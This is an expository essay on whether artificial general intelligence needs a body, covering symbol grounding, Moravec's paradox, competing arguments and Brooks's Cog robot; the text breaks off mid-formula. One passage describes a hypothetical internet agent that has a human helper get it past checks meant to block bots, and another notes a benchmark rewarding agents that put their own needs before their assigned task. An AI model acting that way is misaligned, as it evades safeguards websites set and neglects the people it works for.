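# Embodiment and human-computer interaction as routes to artificial general intelligence

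## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and perform about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. The systems closest to it today are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text, now usually with images and software tools added. Some researchers doubt that this kind of learning is enough. They think a machine will reach general intelligence, or reach it sooner, by acting through a robot's body, the software on a computer, or a close link with a human mind.

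*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) uses a dropped glass to show how much people leave unstated. Whether the glass breaks depends on gravity, on the hardness of whatever it lands on and on whether it is shatterproof, but people who ask the question rarely think of these conditions. A current language model can list them if asked. It can also describe how a crack starts at a flaw in the surface and why the same glass might survive landing on a carpet, though it has never held a glass. A toddler who has just dropped one can explain none of this, but has felt it slip, heard it smash and seen where the pieces went. The remaining dispute is over whether the toddler has something the model lacks, and whether a machine would need it to have general intelligence.

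### What counts as general

The term AGI dates from the early 2000s. According to Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, its users wanted to recover AI's original ambition of reproducing intelligence as a whole. Most of the field had settled for narrower work. The standard example of that work is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) also use this example in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They thought human intelligence too varied for any fine-grained measure of AGI, and borrowed a rougher goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which was to build machines that could do most of the tasks people do for pay.

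There is still no agreed test for AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Musser observed that month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions and still lacks essential parts by others.

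This matters for the question of bodies because the definitions disagree about whether physical skill counts at all. Early descriptions included both mental and physical skills. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Some recent definitions separate the two. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch because it is meant to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. A system with no motor control could score 95% on the similar cognitive measure in *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025). In 2023, Morris and colleagues took the middle position, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that physical abilities make a system more general but are not a prerequisite. *Physical AI* (2026)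 sets a separate goal, "physical AGI", which requires reliable action in the physical world across many domains, at the level of a capable person.

Under the "physical AGI" standard, a machine that cannot act physically fails automatically, even if it can prove theorems. Nilsson's standard also partly depends on physical ability, since much paid work requires hands. We can't conclude anything about minds from either standard. The more important question is whether the abilities that nearly everyone includes in general intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and learning unfamiliar things, can develop fully without a body.

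### Embodiment and grounding

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. Embodiment means having a physical or simulated body through which an agent senses and acts, though whether a simulated body counts is disputed. Tan and Jaiswal accept a virtual environment. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reserve the word for presence in the physical world and call everything else digital. Tan and Jaiswal would therefore call a simulated robot that learns to stack plates in a simulated kitchen embodied, while Ma and Narayanan would not, and the robot's success would support opposite conclusions under the two definitions. The only way to avoid this confusion is to specify each time whether the body is physical or simulated.

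Grounding is the link between a symbol, such as a word, and the thing outside the symbol system that it stands for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked where such a link could come from in the AI programs of the time. Those programs rearranged symbols according to explicit rules that applied to the symbols' shapes and ignored their meaning. A person could read meaning into the results, as a reader does with a book, but that meaning was in the person's head.

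Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry explains one unknown string of characters with other unknown strings, and looking those up only leads to more. This is difficult but perhaps possible. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages in roughly this way, because they already had a first language and knew something about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary, and he thought this was closer to the position of a program that has only symbols to work with.

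The solution Harnad sketched begins with the senses. The system first keeps analog copies of what its sensors receive, such as the many shapes that horses cast on a retina, which let it judge whether two views are alike. It then learns to detect the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" becomes the name of whatever has those features. Once some words are tied to the senses in this way, the system can learn others from definitions. If it can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn "zebra" from a sentence that describes it as a striped horse.

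Harnad's argument does not straightforwardly apply to language models, because they are neural networks, which he did not count as symbol systems and even proposed as the mechanism that learns the features. Still, a model trained only on text is in much the same position as the dictionary learner. Harnad's sketch also relies on sensors, but a camera can supply images without any arms or legs. Ma and Narayanan go further, arguing that a program could ground its symbols in a purely digital environment, provided the environment has consistent rules and the program can act in it and observe the effects. A body is one source of grounding, so people who agree that machines need grounding can still disagree about whether they need bodies.

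### Moravec's paradox

Early failures also contributed a good deal to enthusiasm for robots as a path to intelligence. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as grasping and walking, have been hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

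*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers found that seeing and handling objects was harder to program than reasoning. By 1965 they had programs that proved theorems and solved calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, expecting their "thinking" programs to gather information directly from the world. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

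Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. People overlook these abilities because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and the brain is not well organised for it. People are therefore not very good at it in absolute terms, which makes their performance easier for a machine to surpass. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. Moravec extrapolated the brain's computing power from the retina, so the direction of the comparison is more reliable than its size. Moravec also acknowledged that the explanation came after the fact. Part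 of the pattern still holds. In tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid, but no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

### Necessity, route and demonstration

The claim that AGI "needs embodiment" could mean several different things, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to another.

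The necessity claim is that a system without a body cannot have general intelligence. Tan and Jaiswal defend it, though they grant that particular abilities can reach human level without a body. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that existing AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, as reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* If they are right about language models that never had bodies, the necessity claim is false. But because there is no agreed test for general intelligence, defenders of the claim can reply that these models do not qualify. A generally intelligent robot would show that a machine with a body can have general intelligence, but would leave open whether a machine without one could.

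The route claim is weaker than the necessity claim. It holds that bodies or richer interfaces are the fastest or most promising way to general intelligence. Moravec made it explicitly, expecting the "fastest progress on the hardest problems" to come from robotics. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, likewise present work on embodied systems as a way of achieving AGI. One can consistently accept the route claim and reject the necessity claim, as Ma and Narayanan do. They argue that intelligence without a body is possible, but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build. Judging the route claim means comparing rates of progress. If one team spent a sum on robot experience and another spent the same sum on text, testing both systems on the same unfamiliar problems would provide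 evidence for or against the route claim, but hardly any about the necessity claim.

The demonstration claim holds that only success in the physical world would convince people that a system is generally intelligent. Tan and Jaiswal also make this claim, predicting that most discerning AI researchers will stay unconvinced until a system has operated a robot through long, live, uncontrolled tests in the real world. The best-known test of this sort requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The Foresight Institute's *agi roadmap meeting* reports that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, had remarked that no robot would ever do this, and that a participant in a workshop on AGI turned his remark into a milestone.

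Checking the demonstration claim means looking at what persuades people. Huang and Brockman did not wait for a machine to pass the coffee test, but both have a commercial interest, since Huang sells the chips and Brockman the model. The sceptics are more informative. Among the AGI pioneers whom Musser interviewed about the current models, Joscha Bach wanted a system that learns from far less data, and Ben Goertzel found that the models lacked a creative spark. Neither complained about the lack of a body, though two opinions are a very small sample.

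### Bodies, screens and links to people

The arguments above mostly concern robots, but a body is only one interface through which a machine might learn by acting. An agent with a physical or simulated body receives camera images or other sensor readings and sends movement commands. Physical robots are slow and break. Simulated ones can practise much faster, but their world only approximates the real one.

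A computer's screen and software are another interface. The agent reads the display and works the mouse and keyboard, or writes and runs programs and reads the results. Ma and Narayanan imagine such an agent that must earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small software tools online, tracks which line of work pays best, and asks a cooperative person to transfer money or get past checks that block bots. It has no body in their sense, but program crashes and customers' refusals to pay can still show that it was wrong.

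The remaining interface joins a machine to a person. It may be as ordinary as a better display, or a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. The usual aim is intelligence augmentation, which means making people more capable by giving them better tools or a closer link to computers. Success is harder to interpret here because the person already has general intelligence and the pair's results do not show how much the machine contributed.

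One model can use several of these. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes Astra operating desktop software and also using a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

### How the systems learn

A language model's basic training teaches it to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct token. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Developers repeat this process over enormous quantities of text. Predicting well takes grammar and a good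 deal of knowledge about the world, which is why some researchers expect so much from such a simple exercise.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. An agent has a policy, which turns what it observes into its next action. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Moravec described a kitchen robot that can chop beef with either hand and keeps banging its right elbow on a cabinet. Each collision makes the robot less likely to use its right hand, and it gradually switches to the left. The reward can also come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers now commonly combine training methods, so a language model may have learned first from text and then from the results of its own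 actions, such as running code.

That mixture makes it hard to tell whether a system that performs well through a body, a screen or a link to a person gained general ability by acting through that interface, or can use the interface because of ability it gained elsewhere. A language model that can steer a robot arm on its first day probably gained most of its ability beforehand. If a robot got better at unfamiliar problems on paper after months of handling objects, that would be evidence that the interface produced general ability. Such improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another is called transfer. The cleanest test would give two copies of one system equal amounts of further training, with only one copy acting through the interface, and then give both copies tasks that don't use it. If the copy that had acted through the interface did better, acting taught it something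 general, but an advantage limited to tasks that use the interface would mean it had only learned to operate the interface.

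## Arguments that general intelligence needs a body, and the replies

Most of the case that general intelligence needs a body comes from argument, not from running the two-copies experiment. Defenders of the claim usually start from something true about what bodies do for people and animals. The weak point tends to be the step from there to the conclusion that nothing else could do the same job.

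### Planning in a physical world

Tan and Jaiswal begin with what people want AGI for, which is largely robots that can do anything a person can. A machine in charge of a robot has to understand the body it controls, since a child-sized robot and a truck-sized one would reach the same goal in different ways. They call this their clearest argument and perhaps their least interesting one, because there is an obvious reply: steering and balance belong to robotics, and AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning. Their answer is that even abstract planning depends on physical facts. A route is no use if the ceiling is too low for the robot or the floor can't carry it. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

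1. A system with general intelligence can make plans that work in the physical world.
2. To do so it must understand physical constraints, such as headroom and the strength of floors.
3. Only a system with a body can understand those constraints.
4. Therefore a system with general intelligence must have a body.

Tan and Jaiswal make a good case for the need to understand constraints, but they offer very little support for the claim that only a body can teach them, and their conclusion depends on that claim. Architects look up the strength of a floor rather than testing it with their own weight. A planner with the building's drawings and the robot's dimensions could do the same. It would have more trouble with whatever the drawings leave out, such as a wet patch or a box left in the corridor. A robot that bumps into the box will learn about it, but so will a program that watches a camera feed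 or asks the caretaker. The planner needs a steady supply of information about the physical world, and a body is one way to get it.

Proponents of embodiment also argue that if critics can exclude movement from what counts as AGI, they could exclude vision and language in the same way, until only abstract reasoning remained. Early AI researchers worked with such abstractions and found that they had left out much of what made the problems hard. This is a good reason to distrust a planner that has only handled simplified problems. But it is advice about how to do research, so it supports the claim that embodiment is a route to AGI rather than the claim that AGI needs a body.

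In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, makes solving physical problems part of the definition of AGI. He says a true AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. A system that cannot act physically fails by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. But the definition leaves open whether a system must also learn these tasks through a body. A model that had learned only from text and pictures would meet Spiegel's standard if it could do the tasks once someone connected it to a pair of robot arms.

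### What language leaves out

Tan and Jaiswal argue against relying on language models because, they say, a sentence is only one interpretation of reality. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests a messy room, and "a person smiling" suggests a happy person, though an observer can only guess at the person's mood. More exact wording, such as giving the angle of the mouth in degrees, soon becomes unwieldy and is still incomplete. The sentence "pork belly can be eaten" leaves unstated that the meat must be cooked and that the eater must have no allergy or religious objection.

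Tan and Jaiswal's main example is the question "can I eat this banana, and why?" The answer may depend on who owns the banana, whether the meal has started and whether the fruit is made of wax. They argue that once only ripeness is in question, any explanation must ultimately rely on other people having eaten bananas of a similar shade without coming to harm, and is therefore rooted in embodiment.

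Knowledge learned from language is grounded in embodiment, but in other people's. Somebody had to eat bananas to find out which shade is safe, but an adviser who has never eaten one can learn it from them, just as most people know that certain mushrooms are deadly without having tried one. The adviser does need to know the shade of this particular banana, but a camera can provide that. Like text, a photograph leaves things out, since it may not reveal that the fruit is wax. Eyesight is incomplete too, so incompleteness can't disqualify a source of knowledge unless it also disqualifies sight.

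Spiegel has a more worrying version of the argument, which concerns what training on text produces. Researchers trained a network of the kind used in language models on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that they could work out the position on the board from the network's internal activity, which suggested that it had built a model of the game without ever seeing a board. Spiegel doubts that this carries over to language, because the moves of an Othello game determine the position completely, while many different kitchens could fit the same description. People can also play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, unlike a physical task such as sweeping a floor.

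The network had also learned rules that suited its training games but don't hold in general. One was that if the move B4 doesn't appear before A4, square B4 is empty. Spiegel's explanation is that training rewards only correct prediction, so when a shortcut predicts as well as real understanding and is easier to learn, the network will probably learn the shortcut. A person rejects the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because fridges are bigger than apples. A model could reject it by treating "apple" and "fridge" as separate grammatical categories, with a rule for which may go inside which. Given enough text, it could learn a rule for nearly every such case without needing a notion of size.

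This is a serious hypothesis about language models, but having a body does not prevent an agent from learning shortcuts. A robot that learns from reward also repeats whatever earns it, and if the sponge is always to the left of the sink, the robot may learn to reach left without learning to look for the sponge. Shortcuts become apparent when the situation changes. The best argument for acting in the world is that an agent can change the situation itself and see what happens, while a model that learns from a fixed collection of text is limited to the cases in that collection. Any agent that can try things out has this advantage, including one that only runs programs.

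### Thinking without senses

The neuroscientist Joe Paton asks how a language model could grasp the meaning of "grasp" when it has never grasped anything. His question appears in a personal statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop on neuroscience and AI. It reflects an old view, held by many philosophers, that thought depends on the senses. The symbol grounding problem brought this view into AI. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) states the modern argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires them.

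Chalmers argues against the claim that thought requires senses, which he defines as the claim that a being can think at a given time only if it could sense then or earlier. This definition allows for people who lose their senses and go on thinking. He also counts the body's sense of its own position and condition, so that the claim covers the view that all thought comes from the body.

To refute the claim that thought requires sensing, Chalmers needs only a possible being that thinks and has never sensed anything, which he calls a pure thinker. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something close to this, a man created fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they can't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm his own existence. But the man has senses he isn't using, so Chalmers instead imagines an AI system with no senses or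 mental imagery. It first judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes. This description contains no obvious contradiction, and Chalmers holds that what we can coherently conceive is possible unless we find something that rules it out.

Thinking without senses or a body might be impossible if all concepts are partly made of sensory experience, or if all thinking involves the body or physical action. Chalmers finds good evidence only that some concepts and some thinking are like this. The concept *red* plausibly has a sensory part, but *two* plausibly doesn't. Evidence on mathematical thought in people favours representations that don't belong to any particular sense.

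Chalmers concedes that a pure thinker couldn't fully have the concepts *red*, *painful* or *dancing*, and wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. Its understanding of the outside world would be mostly structural, a matter of which laws relate which quantities. Language would help considerably. A being that could read and write but had no other senses could think about Barack Obama, because its use of the name would trace back through other speakers to the man himself. As in the banana example, that link would depend on other people's senses.

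This argument counts against the strictest form of the necessity claim, that thought without senses is impossible in principle. It is much weaker against a practical form, that no known method would produce general intelligence without a body. A machine can be conceivable even if nobody knows how to build it, and Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born without senses would never come to think. A mind that did only arithmetic would be thinking, too, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

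Chalmers also makes a testable prediction about text-only models. If such a model received a full description in words of the images another model was trained on, the images would give the other model no advantage on questions asked in words, provided both models were powerful enough. GPT-4 came in a text-only version and one that also processed images, and the two scored the same or nearly the same on most of the standardised exams that both took. The full description would be hard to produce, however. Nobody has written out everything in every training photograph, let alone everything a hand feels when it picks up a wet glass.

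### The argument from existing minds

Fellous and colleagues give a simpler argument that general intelligence needs a body. The only agents everyone agrees are intelligent are people and other animals, and all of them have bodies. They see a clear evolutionary continuity between the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees and more advanced kinds of behaviour. They therefore hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

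But a trait that all known cases share need not be a requirement. Every animal that anyone calls intelligent is also made of cells, and few people conclude that intelligence requires cells. Ma and Narayanan make this objection, and probability theory shows how much force it has. Let *E* be the observation that all agreed examples of intelligence have bodies. The strength of *E* as evidence is the ratio

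P(*E* | bodies are necessary) / P(*E* | bodies are not necessary).

The fact that every known general intelligence has a body is very weak evidence that intelligence requires one. We would be certain to observe this if intelligence required a body, but we would be almost as likely to observe it if intelligence didn't, because until recently every candidate came from evolution, which works on organisms that survive and reproduce, and these all have bodies. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore about 1.

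Blake Richards, another contributor to the workshop's report, compares brains and AI systems to birds and airplanes, which both have to deal with lift and friction. Richards uses the comparison to argue that neuroscience and AI study common principles. The argument about bodies doesn't establish whether a body is necessary for intelligence, as lift is for winged flight, or particular to animals, as feathers are to birds. Studying more animals can't settle this. It would take a theory of how intelligence works, or a generally intelligent system without a body.

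Paton thinks that intelligence evolved to control bodies in complicated, changing surroundings, and that this is key to understanding why animals are quick, efficient and good at applying what they learn in new contexts. *A call for embodied AI* (2024) cites a 1963 experiment in which Held and Hein gave two kittens the same visual input on a carousel, but let only one control the movement. Only that kitten's vision developed normally. This is close to an ideal test of whether acting matters, but the ability that suffered was vision itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether acting produces anything more general. Kittens may also differ from neural networks, which can learn to recognise objects from still pictures.

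Fellous and colleagues' argument from known minds fits poorly with their own definition of embodiment. They count simulated systems as embodied if they are autonomous, sense and act on their surroundings, and keep an identity over time. But no known mind has a simulated body, so if known minds were a reliable guide to what intelligence requires, we would have to rule out simulated bodies along with language models. Including simulated bodies means deciding which features of animals matter, and although that decision may well be right, the list of known minds can't justify it.

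### Bodily needs and safety

Most work on embodied AI concerns how a machine interacts with the world around it. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) focus more on the machine's internal state. Animals constantly monitor their hunger, temperature and fatigue and keep them within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Kadambi and colleagues believe these signals also shape attention, memory and the understanding of other people. They use "internal embodiment" for the machine equivalent, in which an agent keeps a lasting model of its own internal state, and argue that models need it to generalise as people do. *Neuron* published the article on April 1, 2026, as McNulty (2026) reported in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*.

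Their main example of what current models lack is the point-light display, a picture or film of about a dozen dots placed on a person's joints. People see a human figure at once. An early version of Google's Gemini mistook one for a constellation. Later versions recognised the upright figure, but when the researchers rotated it by 20 degrees, all three models they tried in October 2025 got it wrong. Four of the same researchers had already built a benchmark of moving displays, and models scored consistently low on it (*Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025).

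The failures are real, but the explanation is doubtful. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience that anchors their perception, but it also mentions that newborns can recognise the figures. Newborns have little bodily experience, so innate visual machinery explains their success better than experience of walking does. Gemini also improved between versions without acquiring a body, and Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect better training and architectures to fix such problems.

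Their argument about safety doesn't depend on the dots. An animal that misjudges a risk may get hurt, and that prospect restrains it. Current AI systems face no such risk. Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, told UCLA Health that without internal costs a system has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors". Training does penalize errors, and the −log *p* penalty is severe for confident wrong predictions. But Iacoboni and his colleagues want a signal that persists while the system is working and restrains it when it is unsure. The signal needn't imitate biology, and could track uncertainty, confidence or processing load. But a "body" of this kind is a few variables in a program, and someone could add them to a language model while still denying that general intelligence needs a body.

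Would machines with needs of their own treat others better? Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this with simulated agents in a setup modelled on food-sharing experiments with monkeys. Two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step and stays there until the agent eats. Only one agent, the possessor, can reach the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. The possessor's reward is the reduction in its "drive" *D*, which measures how far it is from its preferred state:

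*r* = β(*D*<sub>before</sub> − *D*<sub>after</sub>), where β is a positive constant.

When *D* measured only the possessor's own state, the possessor rarely passed food, even when it could observe its partner's energy. It shared only when the researchers added the partner's drive to its own, as *D* = *D*<sub>possessor</sub> + 0.5 *D*<sub>partner</sub>. With this coupling alone, it passed food often and somewhat indiscriminately. When it could also see the partner's energy, it learned to pass food when that energy was low. Sharing depended on the same coupling in two other environments, where the agents could move around.

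So the agent was kind because of a term that the researchers wrote into the reward, not because it had needs of its own. Designers can write such a term for a system with no body, real or simulated. Kadambi and colleagues know of this result and propose coupling too. Their proposed benchmark is harder to reconcile with safety, because it requires an agent to rest or look for food even when this conflicts with its assigned task. An agent that did well would have learned to put its own needs before its task, and it isn't obvious that this would make it safer.

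### An intelligence that lives on the internet

Ma and Narayanan give the most complete argument that general intelligence does not need a body. They collect five established definitions of intelligence and identify four properties that they think would together satisfy all five: motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They then ask what each property requires.

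Motivation means preferring some states of the world to others. Rearranging symbols can't produce such preferences, so they must be grounded in something outside the symbols. Survival is the usual biological example, but Ma and Narayanan regard it as just a hard, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and see no reason why a digital environment couldn't provide an equally hard one. Prediction doesn't need grounding, they argue, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics alone. Cause and effect is more demanding, because an agent has to act, observe what changes and act again in an environment with consistent rules, but a computer system can provide such an environment. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad and a way to find better ones. Programs without bodies have done this for years in chess and Go.

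Their internet agent is meant to show the four working together. It runs on a server, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. Its human helper may carry out direct instructions but may not contribute ideas, so any money the agent makes comes from its own planning. Ma and Narayanan assume that computing power and energy are effectively free, and argue that an optimal version could handle tasks as complex as its helper could. But the agent still relies on the helper's body whenever a website requires proof that a visitor is human. This doesn't count against the agent's intelligence, just as having other people carry things doesn't count against an executive's, but it makes the example less independent of bodies than it first appears.

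They also answer the complaint that digital environments carry too little information. A continuous signal can be recovered exactly from separate samples if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency, and human eyes and ears have limited resolution anyway. This shows that a digital recording can be faithful, but not that anyone has recorded the things that matter, such as the pressure a cook uses to knead dough. On physical intuition, they reply that an agent that never deals with the physical world doesn't need it, and that programs have learned some of it, including the effects of gravity, from images alone.

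The argument has two gaps. First, a Go program can have motivation and learning, and a language model can predict, but showing that each property can exist without a body doesn't show that all four can exist together in one system without a body. The thought experiment has to fill that gap, and it begins by assuming an optimal agent. Second, the four properties don't require breadth. A program that learned one game superbly might have all four, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. An argument about intelligence therefore needs another step to apply to AGI.

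Much of the remaining disagreement depends on definitions, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that different ones could lead to different conclusions. They don't count a simulated body as a body, so their thesis would hold even if general intelligence turned out to require simulated hands. *A call for embodied AI* uses a looser definition, which covers anything that perceives, interacts with and learns from its environment, including an intelligent router in a telecommunications network. The internet agent would easily qualify. Under this definition, the disagreement almost vanishes, because engineers would build much the same thing whether they thought intelligence needed embodiment or, like Ma and Narayanan, thought it needed grounding and interaction.

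The one claim that holds under any choice of definitions is that an agent must be able to act and be corrected by the results. This requires neither physical presence nor a simulated skeleton. Ma and Narayanan still concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich digital world is difficult to build. They add that a physical body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. Their reason for the concession fits poorly with their own example, because if the internet is already complex enough for their agent to become intelligent in, nobody has to build a simulated world first.

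### What would convince people

Tan and Jaiswal's remaining argument is that long success in the real world would be the most convincing evidence of AGI. There is no accepted test, so experts have to judge whether a system has AGI. Superhuman chess and broad knowledge of law and mathematics didn't persuade them, and good results on written tests of common sense would persuade only some. Tan and Jaiswal point out that small children know very little but cope with the real world without anyone having to reboot or retrain them.

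These premises concern what observers would believe, so they can support the demonstration claim but not the necessity claim. A person with near-total paralysis can't walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, but nobody concludes that the person lacks general intelligence. Part of Tan and Jaiswal's reasoning is also that success with a body will be the most convincing sign of AGI because AGI needs a body. It would be circular for them to then use the persuasive power of robots as evidence that a body is needed.

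The claim that general intelligence needs a body to be demonstrated is sensible as a claim about evidence. The real world produces situations that nobody planned, so a long robot trial is hard to pass by memorising answers. But a robot could also fail because its gripper is weak, regardless of how well it reasons. A survey of researchers could test the claim directly.

### Words and measurements

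Several of these disputes, such as whether a simulated robot has a body and whether car repair belongs to general intelligence, would disappear if everyone defined their terms the same way. In a statement for the NeuroAI workshop, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan writes that in the 2000s AGI meant a machine with a human-like ability to learn new tasks, but by the 2020s it had come to mean systems that could do most economically valuable work. Kanan thinks human-like AI requires some form of embodiment but doesn't list it as a requirement for automating work, so whether AGI needs a body depends on which definition is used. Fellous and colleagues suggest that embodiment may turn the "simulated" general intelligence of language models into "actual" general intelligence. This is also a dispute about words until someone names a task on which the two would perform differently.

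Other claims can be tested. Chalmers predicts that images give models no advantage on written questions when the information is equal. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues ran a related test, comparing 30 models on over 1,700 questions about the senses, though this doesn't by itself ensure that the models learned from equal information. If Kadambi and colleagues are right that bodily experience is the missing ingredient, models without it should keep failing at point-light displays even as they improve at other things. Their safety argument also implies that, of two otherwise identical models, the one with a persistent internal signal for uncertainty should make fewer confident mistakes.

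Spiegel makes the boldest forecast, arguing in an essay in The Gradient that training on text, images and actions separately and then joining them is "sure to fail in the near term" as a way to reach human-level AGI, including reasoning about movement. Spiegel would prefer one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving around. Language models' mixed results with a simulated humanoid in 2026 don't settle whether this forecast is right.

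The claim that embodiment is the fastest route to general intelligence is the hardest to make precise. Ma and Narayanan say that embodiment will probably reach it first. Kanan expects the first human-like AI systems by the mid-2030s and says they won't be language models. Neither forecast includes an estimate of how much time a body would save.

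## Cog: the attempt to build intelligence from the body up

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing suggested two ways to start work on thinking machines. One was to begin with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English the way people teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing didn't know which was right and thought people should try both. Two years earlier, in the report *Intelligent Machinery*, he had imagined a machine with cameras, microphones and wheels that would roam the countryside and find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical.

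Chess got most of the attention for the next few decades. The best-known early attempt to build intelligence from the body up was Cog, a humanoid robot that Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on from 1993 to about 2003. The group hoped Cog would develop somewhat as an infant does, starting with eye movements and reaching, and ending with language and imagination.

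### The world as its own model

Brooks began with much simpler robots than Cog. Most mobile robots of the early 1980s sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route through the model, and then moved. Every stage had to work before the robot could do anything, and by the time it moved, the model might be out of date.

In *Intelligence without Representation*, a 1986 MIT memo published in a journal in 1991, Brooks argued that internal models of the world mostly get in the way and that a robot does better to use the world itself as the model. A robot that needs to know where a chair is can look, whereas a stored map will be wrong if the chair has moved since the map was made.

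Brooks shared Moravec's view that perception and movement had taken most of evolutionary history to develop, so he started by building insect-like robots. The plan for Cog depended on his guess that language and reason would be fairly simple once those abilities were in place.

### A robot meets a chair

Brooks called the alternative design the subsumption architecture. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides the controller into layers, each responsible for a behaviour. The bottom layer avoids obstacles, the second makes the robot wander, and the third makes it explore by picking a distant spot and heading for it. Each layer consists of small programs that send short messages along fixed connections. A higher layer can suppress a message in a lower one by blocking it for a set time and substituting its own. Otherwise the lower layers keep running as before.

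Suppose the robot is exploring and a chair stands between it and the far corner of the room.

1. The exploring layer sends out a heading towards the corner. This suppresses the random headings that the wandering layer generates every ten seconds or so.
2. The robot's sonars detect the chair. The avoiding layer treats each echo as a push away from the object and adds the pushes together.
3. A program in the wandering layer combines the total push with the heading, and the robot's path bends around the chair.
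4. Left to itself, the avoiding layer would make the robot turn and flee. The wandering layer's combined command suppresses the command to flee, so the robot goes around the chair instead.
5. If someone slides the chair directly into the robot's path, the avoiding layer stops the motors. Neither of the higher layers suppresses this signal.
6. Once the robot is past the chair, the push fades. The exploring layer has been adding up the robot's movements and sends a corrected heading. Near the corner it stops sending headings, and the robot goes back to wandering.

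The calculation in step 3 is a sum of arrows:

direction of travel = **h** + Σ (*k* / *d*<sub>i</sub>²) **u**<sub>i</sub>

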